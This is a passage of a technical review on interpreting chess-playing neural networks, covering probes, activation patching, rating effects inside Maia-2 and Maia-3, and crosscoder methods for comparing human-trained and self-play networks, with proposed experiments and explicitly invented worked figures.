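To separate the two explanations, researchers would need an opponent whose likely reply is not the best one. Suppose White can make a safe move worth 0.1 on the scale from −1 to +1, or set a trap by offering a pawn. The trap is worth 1 if Black takes the pawn and −0.2 if Black declines. If Black takes it with probability p, the trap's expected value is

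p − 0.2(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.2

This is more than 0.1 when p is above 0.25. White should set the trap against a greedy program that takes every pawn it can, but make the safe move against a strong player who will see the trap.

Researchers could train a network against both kinds of opponent, with an input that identifies the opponent. They could then show it new traps and change only that input. If a probe's predicted reply switched from declining the pawn to taking it, the network would be representing what this opponent will do, not just the best move.

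Patching could then test whether the network uses this prediction. Researchers would copy the activations at the pawn's square from a run where the opponent is greedy into a run where the opponent is strong. If this made the network set the trap, and copying the activations at other squares did not, the network would probably be using the predicted reply to choose its move. This test would not work on the existing Leela networks because they have no input that describes the opponent.

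### The same tests on Maia

No one appears to have published these look-ahead tests on any version of Maia. Jiao and colleagues probed Maia-2 only for concepts a program can label from the current position, and left the study of plans spanning several moves to future work. Monroe and colleagues found features for forks and pins in Maia-3 but did not test whether it represents future moves. Litman found that Maia-3 relies more on deeper layers at higher ratings. This might reflect more look-ahead for stronger players, but it could have other causes.

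Maia-3 would suit a comparison with Leela-CF better than Maia-2 would, because Maia-2's transformer doesn't divide the board into squares. The comparison would require puzzles that both Leela-CF and Maia-3 solve, with Maia-3 set to a high rating.

The researchers would also have to deal with the seven earlier positions in Maia-3's input, which would no longer fit the board after they altered it. When a game has too little history, Maia-3's input repeats the earliest available position. The researchers could therefore repeat the altered position in place of the earlier ones, but they would have to check that this did not change Maia-3's predictions too much.

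If Maia-3 represented its own third move as Leela does, this would show only that human games can also teach a network to look ahead. Maia-3's representation of the opponent's reply would be more informative. Researchers could choose positions where weak players often miss the best reply and change only the opponent's rating in Maia-3's input. Jiao and colleagues always gave both players the same rating in Maia-2, so their experiments could not separate the effect of the opponent's rating from that of the player's own.

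If the encoded reply changed from the best move to a common human mistake, Maia-3 would be representing how a particular kind of opponent plays. The same test on a network trained on games between self-play checkpoints, with the checkpoints' strengths as inputs, would show how much of this a network can learn without human games.

Maia-3 may also have a reason to represent the reply a player expects, which Leela does not need to do. It predicts the player's move, which depends on that expected reply even if the opponent will play something else. When a player rated 1100 leaves the queen where a distant bishop can take it, the best reply is to take the queen, but the player probably hasn't seen that move. If Maia-3 encoded the capture less strongly as the player's rating fell, while the opponent's rating stayed the same, it might be tracking what the player foresees. Researchers would then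 have to show that this change affects the predicted move, since the network might just be calculating less at low ratings.

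## Changing the player's rating inside a human-trained network

Researchers can avoid most of the mismatches between Maia and Leela by comparing a human-trained network with itself, which is the cleanest comparison available. Maia-2 and Maia-3 take the players' ratings as input, so a researcher can run either network twice on the same position, once with both players rated 1100 and once with both rated 2000. The weights and the board stay the same, so any difference in the activations or the predicted move must come from the ratings.

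The drawback is that both runs depend on human data, so subtracting one from the other removes everything that weak and strong players have in common, including human habits. If players at every level favour captures more than Leela does, the comparison will not show it. Strong and weak people also differ in some of the same ways as strong and weak programs, so a feature that changes with the rating may reflect only playing strength.

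Maia-2 suits this experiment better than Maia-3 in one respect, because the only position it receives is the current one. Maia-3 also receives seven earlier positions, which can show play that doesn't match the stated rating. Like Karvonen's network, Maia-3 may estimate a player's skill from the moves.

### How the rating enters Maia-2

Maia-2 first uses a convolutional network to turn the board into eight feature maps, each with one number for every square. Two transformer blocks then combine the maps, and the ratings enter only in these blocks.

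Maia-2 sorts players into 11 rating groups, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and has a learned vector for each group. Each attention head uses the two players' vectors to calculate a vector r, which it adds to every query. The attention score between feature maps i and j is then

(q_i + r) · k_j / √d = q_i · k_j / √d + r · k_j / √d

The last term does not depend on i, so within a head, changing the rating shifts the score of map j by the same amount for every query. Suppose a head gives two maps equal weight, and a new rating raises only the first map's score, by 1.1. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the first map now has about three times the weight of the second. Because k_j depends on the position, the same rating change can have different effects in different positions.

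After the second block, Maia-2 averages the results into a list of 1,024 numbers, and an output layer turns this list into move probabilities. The output layer is the same at every rating, so whenever a new rating changes the predicted move, the list must have changed too.

### From a blunder to the best move

Jiao and colleagues asked whether Maia-2 plays worse at low ratings because it holds less knowledge about the position or because it uses its knowledge differently. They count a concept as held if a probe can read it from the activations, and as used if Maia-2 chooses a move that deals with it.

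Jiao and colleagues started with Lichess positions that had Stockfish evaluations and ran Maia-2 on each one at all 11 rating settings. They kept 2.28 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a wrong move at low ratings, then switches to the best move as the rating rises and keeps predicting it. Tang and colleagues call such positions transitional, and found that they make up about 22% of positions for Maia-2 and 17% for the original Maia networks. Jiao and colleagues then kept only the positions where the move predicted at the lowest rating cuts the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points, which left 1,147,280.

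A program can check each of the 172 concepts on the board. For each of the 64 squares, one concept is whether the player to move has a piece there that is attacked more times than it is defended, and another is whether the opponent has such a piece there. These make up 128 of the concepts, and the other 44 include forks, pins, exposed kings and open files. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rating move addresses at least one concept that the low-rating move does not address. For example, the high-rating move might defend an attacked knight that the low-rating move leaves in danger.

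The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept, rating group and transformer block, using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy for a given concept varied little across ratings, with an average standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one rating also worked at others, and even those trained at the highest rating and tested at the lowest were about 93% accurate.

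When Maia-2 predicts that a weak player will leave a knight to be captured, its activations still encode that the knight is in danger. Training favors keeping this information because the model has to detect an attack to predict how many players at a given level will miss it and how the others will respond.

The player who misses the attack does not know about it, but Maia-2 can predict the mistake without lacking the same information. Jiao and colleagues make the related point that a simulated student can make realistic mistakes without having a real student's gaps in knowledge.

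### Recovering the better move

If the low-rating activations contain enough information to find the best move, a small change to the network might be enough to make it choose that move. In their first experiment, Jiao and colleagues froze everything except the output layer, which holds about 8% of the parameters, and trained that layer to choose the best move at every rating. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, then tested each layer on new positions with the same concept.

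In their second experiment, they amplified features inside the network and left the output layer unchanged. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from the second transformer block and found the features that best indicated each concept. They multiplied up to 20 of these features by a factor of 2 to 20, using training positions to choose the settings. As a control, they did the same with random features. The table shows how often each version chose the best move.

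| Rating given to Maia-2 | Original network | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The original network's accuracy rises so steeply partly because the researchers selected only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong in the lowest rating group and right in the highest. The 14.4% in the first row comes entirely from players rated 1100 to 1199.

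At the ratings where Maia-2 originally chose a worse move, retraining the output layer cut the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0% and the share of moves that ignored the concept from 93.7% to 4.1%.

Jiao and colleagues also tested whether the new layers had just learned special rules for low-rating activations. They retrained the output layer on activations from the highest rating only, and it still chose the best move in 80.0% of positions in the lowest rating band. So a rule learned from the activations for strong players works on most of the activations for weak ones.

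Before the retraining, the output layer already chose the best move from the highest-rating activations in all of these positions. More training on the same activations could not teach it new answers for the training positions, so it must mainly have strengthened its preference for the moves it already chose. That stronger preference was enough to change its choice at low ratings too.

The retrained output layers may have partly relied on a shortcut. In every training position for the concept "the piece on e4 is in danger", the best move saves that piece, often by moving it. A layer could do fairly well by favouring moves from e4 and mostly ignoring the rest of the board. Such a layer would do badly on other concepts, and Jiao and colleagues found that retrained layers performed worse than the original on other concepts at most ratings. They interpret this as evidence that each layer brings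 out knowledge of its own concept, but the shortcut could also explain it. Retraining an output layer on an untrained copy of Maia-2 would show how well a layer can do with the shortcut alone.

This objection applies less to the feature experiment because it keeps the original output layer. The experiment recovered fewer of the best moves, but far more than amplifying random features did, and it changed the probes' average accuracy by less than one percentage point. So in many positions, the information about the threat was present at low ratings but too weak to change the move.

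This makes the distinction between having knowledge and using it less clear. A probe can be just as accurate when a signal is half as strong, as long as the signal still stands out from the noise, so a low rating might work partly by weakening the signal for a threat. Researchers could test this by comparing both the strength of the same features and the accuracy of the probes across ratings.

### Limits of the Maia-2 experiments

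The probes' stability probably comes partly from Maia-2's design. The convolutional stage analyses the board before the rating enters, and each transformer block adds its output to its input instead of replacing the input. Information about attacked pieces therefore tends to survive at every rating unless a block cancels it.

Tang and colleagues also trained Maia-2 to list every legal move through an extra output, which uses the same 1,024 numbers as the move prediction. Legal moves do not depend on the rating, so Maia-2 has to keep much of the information behind concepts such as "can capture the queen" at every rating. Maia-3 lacks this extra output, and its ratings enter together with the board, so they can affect every layer. Stable probes would therefore be more surprising in Maia-3.

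Another limit is that all 172 concepts describe the current board, and none requires following a sequence of moves. Beginners may miss a three-move combination for a different reason than they miss an attacked knight, and Maia-2 may fail to represent the combination at low ratings. The concepts also don't describe people, so the stable accuracy doesn't show whether Maia-2 represents something like "this player will probably miss the attack".

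Probes can mislead in other ways. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson) examines concept probing in chess and notes that recent studies have questioned its reliability. In this case, the output-layer and feature experiments provide some independent support.

The positions are also a narrow selection. Only about a fifth of all positions are transitional for Maia-2, and Jiao and colleagues kept about half of those they found. Their selection leaves out every position in which Maia-2 gets the move wrong even at the highest rating, where missing knowledge is a more likely explanation for the error.

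Recovering a good move also does not show how the rating produced the bad one. Jiao and colleagues point out that the rating acts inside the transformer blocks, while their most successful change was to the output layer. Activation patching could locate the original mechanism more directly. Researchers could run Maia-2 at a low rating but copy in the attention weights from a high-rating run, one head at a time. If copying the weights from a few heads restored the best move, the rating would mainly affect the move through those heads in these positions.

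Jiao and colleagues also suggest that an AI model's poor performance under one set of test conditions may understate what it could do with the knowledge it has. They add that their results don't show that language models work the same way, or that a model that performs poorly is hiding its abilities.

### Where the rating acts in Maia-3

Litman asked which parts of Maia-3 matter most at different ratings. The experiments used the 23-million-parameter version, which has eight layers with 16 attention heads in each. Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of one chosen move changed. (The score, or logit, is the number the network gives a move before turning it into a probability.)

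A single number then summarises how deep in the network the important heads lie:

C = Σ ℓ m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ

Here ℓ is the layer's number, from 0 to 7, and m_ℓ is the total size of the changes caused by removing heads in that layer. Litman calls C the causal centre of mass. If heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 0.6 and heads in layer 6 have 0.2, C is (1.2 + 1.2)/0.8 = 3. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 0.6, C rises to 4, even though the effect in layer 2 is unchanged.

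Litman began with moves that fork the king and queen, using 500 positions for each type of forking piece, because such moves are easy to define and nearly always good. The main result uses only the positions in which the fork was Maia-3's top choice at every rating. As controls, Litman measured two other moves on the same boards, the most likely move that was not a fork and the most likely blunder that left a piece open to capture. The table shows how many layers deeper C moved between ratings of 700 and 2500.

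| Forking piece | Fork | Best other move | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Bishop | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Knight | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

C rose at each of the 18 rating steps for forks by every type of piece, and more than half of the increase came below a rating of 1200. Maia-3 mixes its "weak" and "strong" vectors in proportion to the rating, so each 100-point step changes the input by the same amount. The network is therefore more sensitive to rating differences among beginners than among strong players, at least for these moves.

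The controls suggest that the shift does not simply reflect Maia-3's growing confidence in good moves as the rating rises. C also rose for the other moves and the blunders, even though they became less likely at higher ratings. A second measurement, made without removing heads, also supported the result. When Litman passed the activations from each layer straight to the output, the fork reached 75% of its final score later in the network at higher ratings.

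A broader version of the confidence explanation could still explain some of the shift. Strong players are more consistent, so at high ratings Maia-3 may separate good moves from bad ones more sharply. Late heads could do this by pushing good moves up and bad moves down. Litman's measure counts both as larger effects, so C would rise for every kind of move. This might explain the shift of 0.2 to 0.3 layers in the controls, but not why knight forks shift much further than other moves on the same boards.

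The extra depth also does not appear to measure how far ahead Maia-3 looks. Litman repeated the test on Lichess puzzles and subtracted the shift of the best other move in each position. The remaining shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for two moves and 0.12 for three. If a higher rating made Maia-3 calculate further, the longer checkmates should have shifted more. Litman notes a resemblance to human players, who plan further ahead as they gain expertise, but the puzzle results give little support for the same explanation in Maia-3.

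One attention head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. One head in layer 5 and one in layer 7 had four to eight times as much effect on knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest, and at the highest rating they accounted for 30% of the total effect. The layer 5 head's attention follows the way a knight moves. Raising the rating therefore seems to add specialised computation in later layers while leaving the earlier computation in place.

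This fits the idea that Maia makes fuller use of the same knowledge at higher ratings, but the late heads may also compute facts that the network does not compute for weaker players. Jiao and colleagues' fork concepts cannot settle this, because they describe forks already on the board, while Litman studied forks that a player could make on the next move. Researchers could train probes to detect whether a safe knight fork is available, then test them in every layer of Maia-3 at low and high ratings. If the probes worked equally well at both, the rating would mainly affect how Maia-3 uses information about the fork. If they worked only at high ratings, Maia-3 would probably not be detecting the fork for weak players.

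Litman's detailed results come from one size of Maia-3, although early tests on the two other sizes gave similar results.

### A head that suppresses pointless knight moves

The attention head that first looked like a fork detector is in a smaller version of Maia-3, with 5 million parameters. In *fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing*, Litman set the rating to 2700 and removed this head. A knight fork then stopped being the network's top move in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any of the other heads tested had this effect in at most 11 positions.

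Those positions contained only knight forks, so they could not show whether the head responded to forks or to knight moves. When Litman tried pawn forks, removing the head made almost no difference. Litman then tested knight moves that Maia-3 gave a probability of 2% or less. Removing the head raised the scores of these moves by an average of 0.78 if they created no threat and 0.27 if they did. Litman therefore now describes the head as suppressing pointless knight moves.

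The test is slightly circular, because a head that lowers the scores of knight moves is likely to be found when a researcher selects knight moves with low scores. The difference between quiet and attacking moves is better evidence. But a self-play network would also benefit from such a head, because pointless knight moves waste time against any opponent.

We would learn more about people from how the rating affects this head. Beginners make more aimless moves, so Maia-3 has to suppress these moves less at low ratings. The head's output might weaken, or it might stay the same while later layers give it less weight. In the second case, Maia-3 would still mark a move as pointless while predicting that the player will make it.

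### Why some concepts become easier to read at higher ratings

The stable probe results in Maia-2 seem to conflict with *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines*, in which many concepts were easier to read from networks that imitated stronger players. One explanation is that a network trained on all ratings can learn a concept from strong players' games and still have it available when predicting weak players' moves, while a network trained only on weak players has no strong games to learn from.

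However, Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 for four concepts and found that, after the transformer blocks, Stockfish's overall evaluation and its score for White's pieces became easier to read as the rating rose. Whether a player had two bishops or could capture the queen was equally easy to read at every rating. So whether a concept becomes easier to read as the rating rises depends on the type of concept as well as on how the network was trained.

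Most of Jiao and colleagues' concepts resemble the second pair, since simple rules can check them. An overall evaluation instead weighs many facts against one another. At low ratings, Maia-2 may keep the facts but give them weights that suit strong play less well. Maia-2 also has to predict who will win, and a small advantage matters less between beginners, who often lose it again. Keeping an exact evaluation would then help its predictions less at low ratings.

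Researchers could test these explanations by training one small Maia-3 on all ratings and several others on one rating band each, with the same architecture and number of games. They would then probe every network for simple facts and evaluations. If simple facts became harder to read only in the networks trained on weak players, separate training would explain much of the conflict. If evaluations became harder to read at low ratings in every network, the type of concept would explain more of it.

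### Repeating the experiment without human games

The Maia-2 results suggest that some human-specific knowledge lies in how a network turns what it knows about the game into moves. The human-specific knowledge might be spread over the weights that connect ordinary chess features to moves, rather than forming a separate feature.

Sandmann and colleagues showed that Leela also fails to use some of what it computes, so a network can have this gap without being trained to imitate people. The question is whether a network trained to imitate programs of different strengths would ignore the same threats as Maia-2.

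The control network proposed earlier, which learns from the moves of self-play checkpoints and takes their strength as an input, could answer this. Small networks would be enough for a first test. Monroe and colleagues trained a 5-million-parameter Maia-3 and a 4-million-parameter network that learned from Leela's games. Both have eight layers with 256 numbers per square, so their layers are easier to compare than those of the full-sized Maia-3 and Leela-CF. The 4-million-parameter network took about four days to train on a single graphics processor. It has no input for playing strength, so researchers would have to train a new version with one.

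They would then repeat Jiao and colleagues' experiment on both networks, at settings where the two blunder about equally often. Suppose the probes show that both networks detect nearly all attacks on the queen. At the weak setting, the human-trained network might ignore 30% of attacks from distant bishops and 10% of attacks from nearby pawns, while the network trained on checkpoints ignores 20% of each. The two networks would represent the same facts about the board but use them differently. That difference would be a good candidate for human-specific knowledge if it were larger than the difference between two copies trained with different random seeds.

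Researchers could also freeze the network trained on checkpoints, with its strength input fixed, and retrain only the output layer on human moves, as in the test proposed earlier for Leela. They would need a separate output layer for each rating band, because adding the rating as an input to a single linear layer would change a given move's score by the same amount in every position. That could not capture which threats weak players miss.

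If the new layers predicted human blunders almost as well as Maia-3 does, the human-specific part would be how they combine features the frozen network already has. If they did much worse, researchers would have reason to look for individual features that exist only in Maia-3.

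## Comparing the two kinds of network feature by feature

No one appears to have published a feature-by-feature comparison of Maia with Leela or AlphaZero, or of a human-trained Go network with a self-play one. Tomlin and colleagues came closest by running the same probes on both kinds of Go network, but a probe can detect only what it has labels for. Monroe and colleagues extracted 8,192 features from two middle layers of an early version of Maia-3 but did not do the same for Leela-CF.

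*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) extracts features from Leela, a self-play network, and separates those that good and bad lines of play share from those that differ. This compares two lines of play within one network. Poupart suggests learning one set of features for several versions of a network as future work. Researchers who study language models already have tools of this kind.

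### Translating one network's activations into the other's

Individual activations in Maia-3 and Leela-CF do not correspond, but researchers can get around this by fitting a linear map. Let a_M be Maia-3's activations for a square and a_L be Leela-CF's for the same square in the same position. The map consists of a matrix T and a vector b that minimise the total of

‖a_M − (T a_L + b)‖²

over many squares and positions.

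Suppose Leela-CF stores the number of attackers of a square, p, and the number of defenders, q, while Maia-3 stores p + q and p − q. No activation in one network equals an activation in the other, but a linear map converts between them exactly. Now suppose Maia-3 also stores r, the chance that the player overlooks the attack. If no weighted sum of Leela-CF's activations gives r, a linear map from Leela-CF to Maia-3 will leave an error, which might contain human-specific knowledge.

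A fitted map can make unrelated representations look similar. *MetaOthello* (2026) compared the directions that represent board facts in networks trained on two versions of Othello. After the best possible rotation, the similarity was above 0.90 in most layers, on a scale where 1 means identical, but random matrices aligned the same way reached about 0.68. A comparison of Maia-3 with Leela-CF would need a similar baseline, such as a map fitted to untrained copies, and should measure the error on positions not used to fit the map.

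Researchers can also test the translated activations by model stitching, which means feeding one network's translated activations into the later layers of another. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the method back to 2015. For chess, Leela-CF would process the position up to a middle layer, the map would translate its activations, and Maia-3's later layers would use them to predict the human move. The map would need the players' ratings as extra inputs, since Leela-CF never receives them. If the combined network matched almost as many human moves as Maia-3 does, Leela-CF's activations would contain almost everything that Maia-3's later layers need.

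A linear map does not show which features differ, though. It can also miss a feature that matters for a few moves but accounts for very little of the variation in the activations.

### How a crosscoder separates shared and exclusive features

A crosscoder learns one list of features for both networks. From the two sets of activations it calculates a strength f_i for each feature i, which is zero for most features on most squares. Each feature also has two decoder vectors, d_i^M for Maia-3 and d_i^L for Leela-CF. The crosscoder rebuilds Maia-3's activations by adding up f_i d_i^M over all features, plus a constant, and does the same for Leela-CF with d_i^L. In its original form, training minimises

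‖error for Maia-3‖² + ‖error for Leela-CF‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i^M‖ + ‖d_i^L‖)

The last term keeps the number of active features small. It also charges for the length of each decoder vector separately, so if a feature does nothing to rebuild Leela-CF's activations, training shrinks d_i^L towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures the result:

R_i = ‖d_i^M‖ / (‖d_i^M‖ + ‖d_i^L‖)

If the two vectors have lengths 1.9 and 0.1, R_i is 0.95 and the feature belongs almost entirely to Maia-3. If both have length 1, R_i is 0.5 and the networks share it.

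Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The features fell into three clear groups, one shared and one exclusive to each model, with 4,000 to 5,000 features in each exclusive group. But the researchers could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. They suggest this happens because the crosscoder has too few features to describe everything. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so a feature that helps only one model has to explain more to be worth including. The crosscoder therefore combines several ideas in that feature. They reproduced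 this effect with artificial data.

They also found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models they compared, and could not fully explain why. So if 8% of the features in both Maia-3 and Leela-CF were exclusive, that would not show that each network had learned the same amount that the other had not.

Some features that look exclusive to one model are really shared. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. In complete shrinkage, a feature is present in both models but weaker in one, and the penalty pushes its decoder vector for that model to zero. A feature for attacked queens could look exclusive to Maia-3 just because Leela-CF represents it more weakly. In latent decoupling, the model that seems to lack the feature does contain the information, but the crosscoder reconstructs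 it from a different combination of features.

Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by checking how well each supposedly exclusive feature could explain the other model's activations. They compared a base language model with its chat version. The original type of crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the check. The BatchTopK version has no penalty on vector length and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of examples. Most of its exclusive features passed.

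Their check takes a feature's decoder vector from one model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the other model. This makes sense only when both models use the same coordinates, as a base model and its chat version roughly do. Maia-3 and Leela-CF don't, so researchers would have to fit a new direction in Leela-CF instead of reusing the one from Maia-3.

### Reserving features for each network

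Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the crosscoder to make exclusive features easier to find. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the list into three parts before training. One part can read and rebuild only the first model's activations, one only the second's, and the third is shared. For the chess networks, the loss would be

‖a_M − â_M‖² + ‖a_L − â_L‖² + α L_aux

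where â_M uses only shared features and those reserved for Maia-3, and â_L uses only shared features and those reserved for Leela-CF. The last term, L_aux, brings features that have stopped responding back into use. The number of active features is limited by BatchTopK. A reserved feature has a relative decoder norm of exactly 0 or 1, and the other network's error no longer affects its training.

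Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions, and made 2.5% of them exclusive to each of two imaginary models. Each example combined a few active concepts. They passed the second model's concepts through a random linear map with a shift to imitate a difference in architecture. They then trained three kinds of crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations.

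The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the other two kinds, especially when it had fewer features than there were concepts. All three kinds learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated features. But the dedicated-feature crosscoder also usually produced more false positives. Some were dedicated features that had learned shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. It is less worthwhile for measuring human-specific knowledge, because false positives make the human-trained network look more distinctive than it is.

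The artificial test is also easier in one respect than comparing real networks. Every shared concept in it had exactly one direction in each model, and a linear map connected the two. Real networks may divide the same information into different concepts.

All of Jiralerspong and Bricken's results on real models come from language models. They compared Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with a version of DeepSeek. They found a feature in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, one in Llama for claims of American superiority, and one in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying or reversing the Qwen feature changed Qwen's answers but had almost no effect on Llama's.

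These were the clearest cases. Most features the method assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. When Jiralerspong and Bricken retrained the crosscoder with other random seeds, the Qwen feature appeared every time, but the Llama feature appeared only in some runs. They also stress that an exclusive feature is one with no direct linear counterpart in the other model. Llama may well represent the Party's positions without having a single direction for agreeing with them.

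Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that both standard and dedicated-feature crosscoders also tend to miss small changes that further training makes to a model, because rare, faint features contribute little to the total error. A feature for threats that weak players overlook might be just as rare and faint. Their version adds a loss for the difference between the two models' activations, but subtracting the activations of two separately trained networks is meaningless unless researchers first fit a linear map between them.

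### A design for Maia-3 and Leela-CF

Activations are easier to match between chess networks than between language models. Two language models may divide the same sentence into different pieces, so Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a special procedure to match the pieces. Maia-3 and Leela-CF divide the board into the same 64 squares, so each position provides 64 matched pairs of activations. Collecting 100 million pairs, as many as Jiralerspong and Bricken used, would take about 1.6 million positions, although pairs from the same board are less varied than pairs from different texts.

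Half the positions could come from human games and half from Leela's self-play games. Researchers should also include extra positions in which people often blunder, since a crosscoder devotes little of its capacity to features that are rarely active.

Comparing one fixed layer from each network could miss a match, because the networks differ in depth and Litman found that the layers that matter most in Maia-3 change with the rating. Lindsey and colleagues suggest training the crosscoder on several layers when it is unclear which ones correspond, and they have trained one on ten layers from each of three language models. Training crosscoders on a few pairs of layers and then searching every layer of Leela-CF for each candidate would take less compute.

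Researchers would run Maia-3 on each position at several ratings, such as 1100, 1500 and 1900. Leela-CF's activations would be the same each time, so the crosscoder would have to treat any change the rating causes in Maia-3 as exclusive to that network, even if the change only encoded the rating itself. Judging these features therefore requires a control network that takes playing strength as an input. Training one crosscoder at a single rating would also help, because it avoids this problem.

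The rating also tests the method itself, because a crosscoder that finds no Maia-only feature for it is unlikely to find subtler differences. The crosscoder should also find shared features for facts that both networks certainly represent. *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scored sparse autoencoders by how well their features matched labelled facts about chess and Othello boards. The autoencoders scored much higher on trained networks than on networks with random weights, so the same scores could show whether a crosscoder has learned enough to be worth using.

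### When a feature should count as human-specific

A feature should count as human-specific only if it is absent from the self-play network and strength-matched controls, it reappears when researchers retrain the human-trained network, and it matters more for predicting people's moves than for finding good moves.

To test whether Leela-CF lacks a feature found in Maia-3, researchers should try to predict the feature's strength from Leela-CF's activations on all 64 squares, in every layer. The two networks might record the same bishop's attack on a queen in different places, Maia-3 on the queen's square and Leela-CF on the bishop's. A crosscoder that matches squares would then wrongly report two features, each exclusive to one network. Researchers should then repeat the test on a second Maia-3 and on a control network trained to choose engine moves in the same positions. If the predictions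 explained 80% of the feature's variation using the second Maia-3, but only 20% using Leela-CF and 25% using the control, the feature would be a strong candidate for one that Leela-CF lacks.

Researchers have to retrain both the networks and the crosscoder, since either can produce differences by chance. To match features across two copies of Maia-3, they can check whether the features respond on the same squares of the same positions.

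To test the last criterion, researchers would subtract f_i d_i^M from Maia-3's activations wherever the feature is active, then measure how much the loss, −log p, changes for the move a person played and for the best move. Removing a feature that detects undefended pieces should make both moves harder to predict. If a feature makes Maia-3 expect a player rated 1100 to overlook a distant bishop, removing it should make the human blunder harder to predict but could make Maia-3 give the best move a higher probability. Removing random features of similar strength would show how much the loss changes when any such feature is removed.

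This criterion is not enough without the control network. A feature that spreads probability over more moves when the rating is low would also help predict weak players' moves and make it harder to choose the best move. But it would help just as much to predict the moves of weak programs, so a network trained on programs of different strengths should have it too.

### A worked example with invented figures

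No one has run this comparison, so the figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose researchers train three standard BatchTopK crosscoders, each on Maia-3 and one of three other networks. All three use the same positions, number of features and cut-off for the relative decoder norm.

| Network compared with Maia-3 | Features found only in Maia-3 (invented) | Main differences from Maia-3 |
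|---|---|---|
| A second Maia-3 | 5% | Random seed |
| Control trained on engine moves in the same positions | 6.5% | Random seed and who chose the moves |
| Leela-CF | 8% | Random seed, who chose the moves, training positions, strength, size and inputs |

The 5% in the first row cannot reflect anything about people, because both networks learned from the same human games. Subtracting it from the 8% for Leela-CF leaves 3 percentage points to explain. The control differs from Maia-3 by 6.5%, which is 1.5 points more than chance. Because the control learned from the same positions as Maia-3, we can attribute these 1.5 points to training Maia-3 to predict human moves. The other 1.5 points come from the remaining differences between Maia-3 and Leela-CF.

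This conclusion assumes that the control matches Maia-3 in architecture, inputs, strength and form of target, so that only the choice of moves differs. It also assumes that the crosscoder makes the same number of mistakes in all three comparisons, that chance produces the same 5% in each, and that the effects add without overlapping. If chance and the training target instead act independently, some features will be exclusive for both reasons, and the share due to the target becomes 1 − 0.935/0.95, or about 1.6%.

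The assumption about chance matters most. If another pair of Maia-3 networks gave 6% instead of 5%, only 0.5 points would remain. Researchers would therefore need to train several copies of each network. They could start with the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, which took about a week to train on two A100 graphics processors.

The subtraction does not identify which features are human-specific. With 32,768 features, about 2,130 (6.5%) would separate Maia-3 from the control, but fewer than a quarter of those, about 490 (1.5% of all features), would result from the human moves. Checking other seeds would help identify them. If 80% of the features that result from human moves reappeared in a copy of Maia-3 trained from another seed, compared with 10% of those due to chance, about 71% of the features that reappeared would come from human moves.

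Researchers could not get the percentages in the table from a dedicated-feature crosscoder, because they decide in advance how many features to reserve for each network. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% for each model in their main experiments, and would have had the same 5% even if the models had been identical. Researchers could use such a crosscoder to search for candidate features, then count how many pass the tests above.

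### Features that divide the board differently

If Maia-3 has one broad feature for any distant attack on the queen and Leela-CF has narrow ones for attacks by bishops, rooks and queens, a crosscoder may classify each of the four as exclusive to its own network. Predicting Maia-3's feature from Leela-CF's activations would reveal the mistake, because the three narrow features add up to the broad one.

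The reverse case is harder, because if Maia-3 has the three narrow features and Leela-CF has only the broad one in a given layer, no weighted sum can recover which piece is attacking. Leela-CF might still compute this by combining the broad feature with the pieces on the board. A small nonlinear network trained on Leela-CF's activations could test whether it does, but a powerful enough network could compute almost any fact about the position on its own. Training the same network on only the raw board would show how much Leela-CF's activations contribute.

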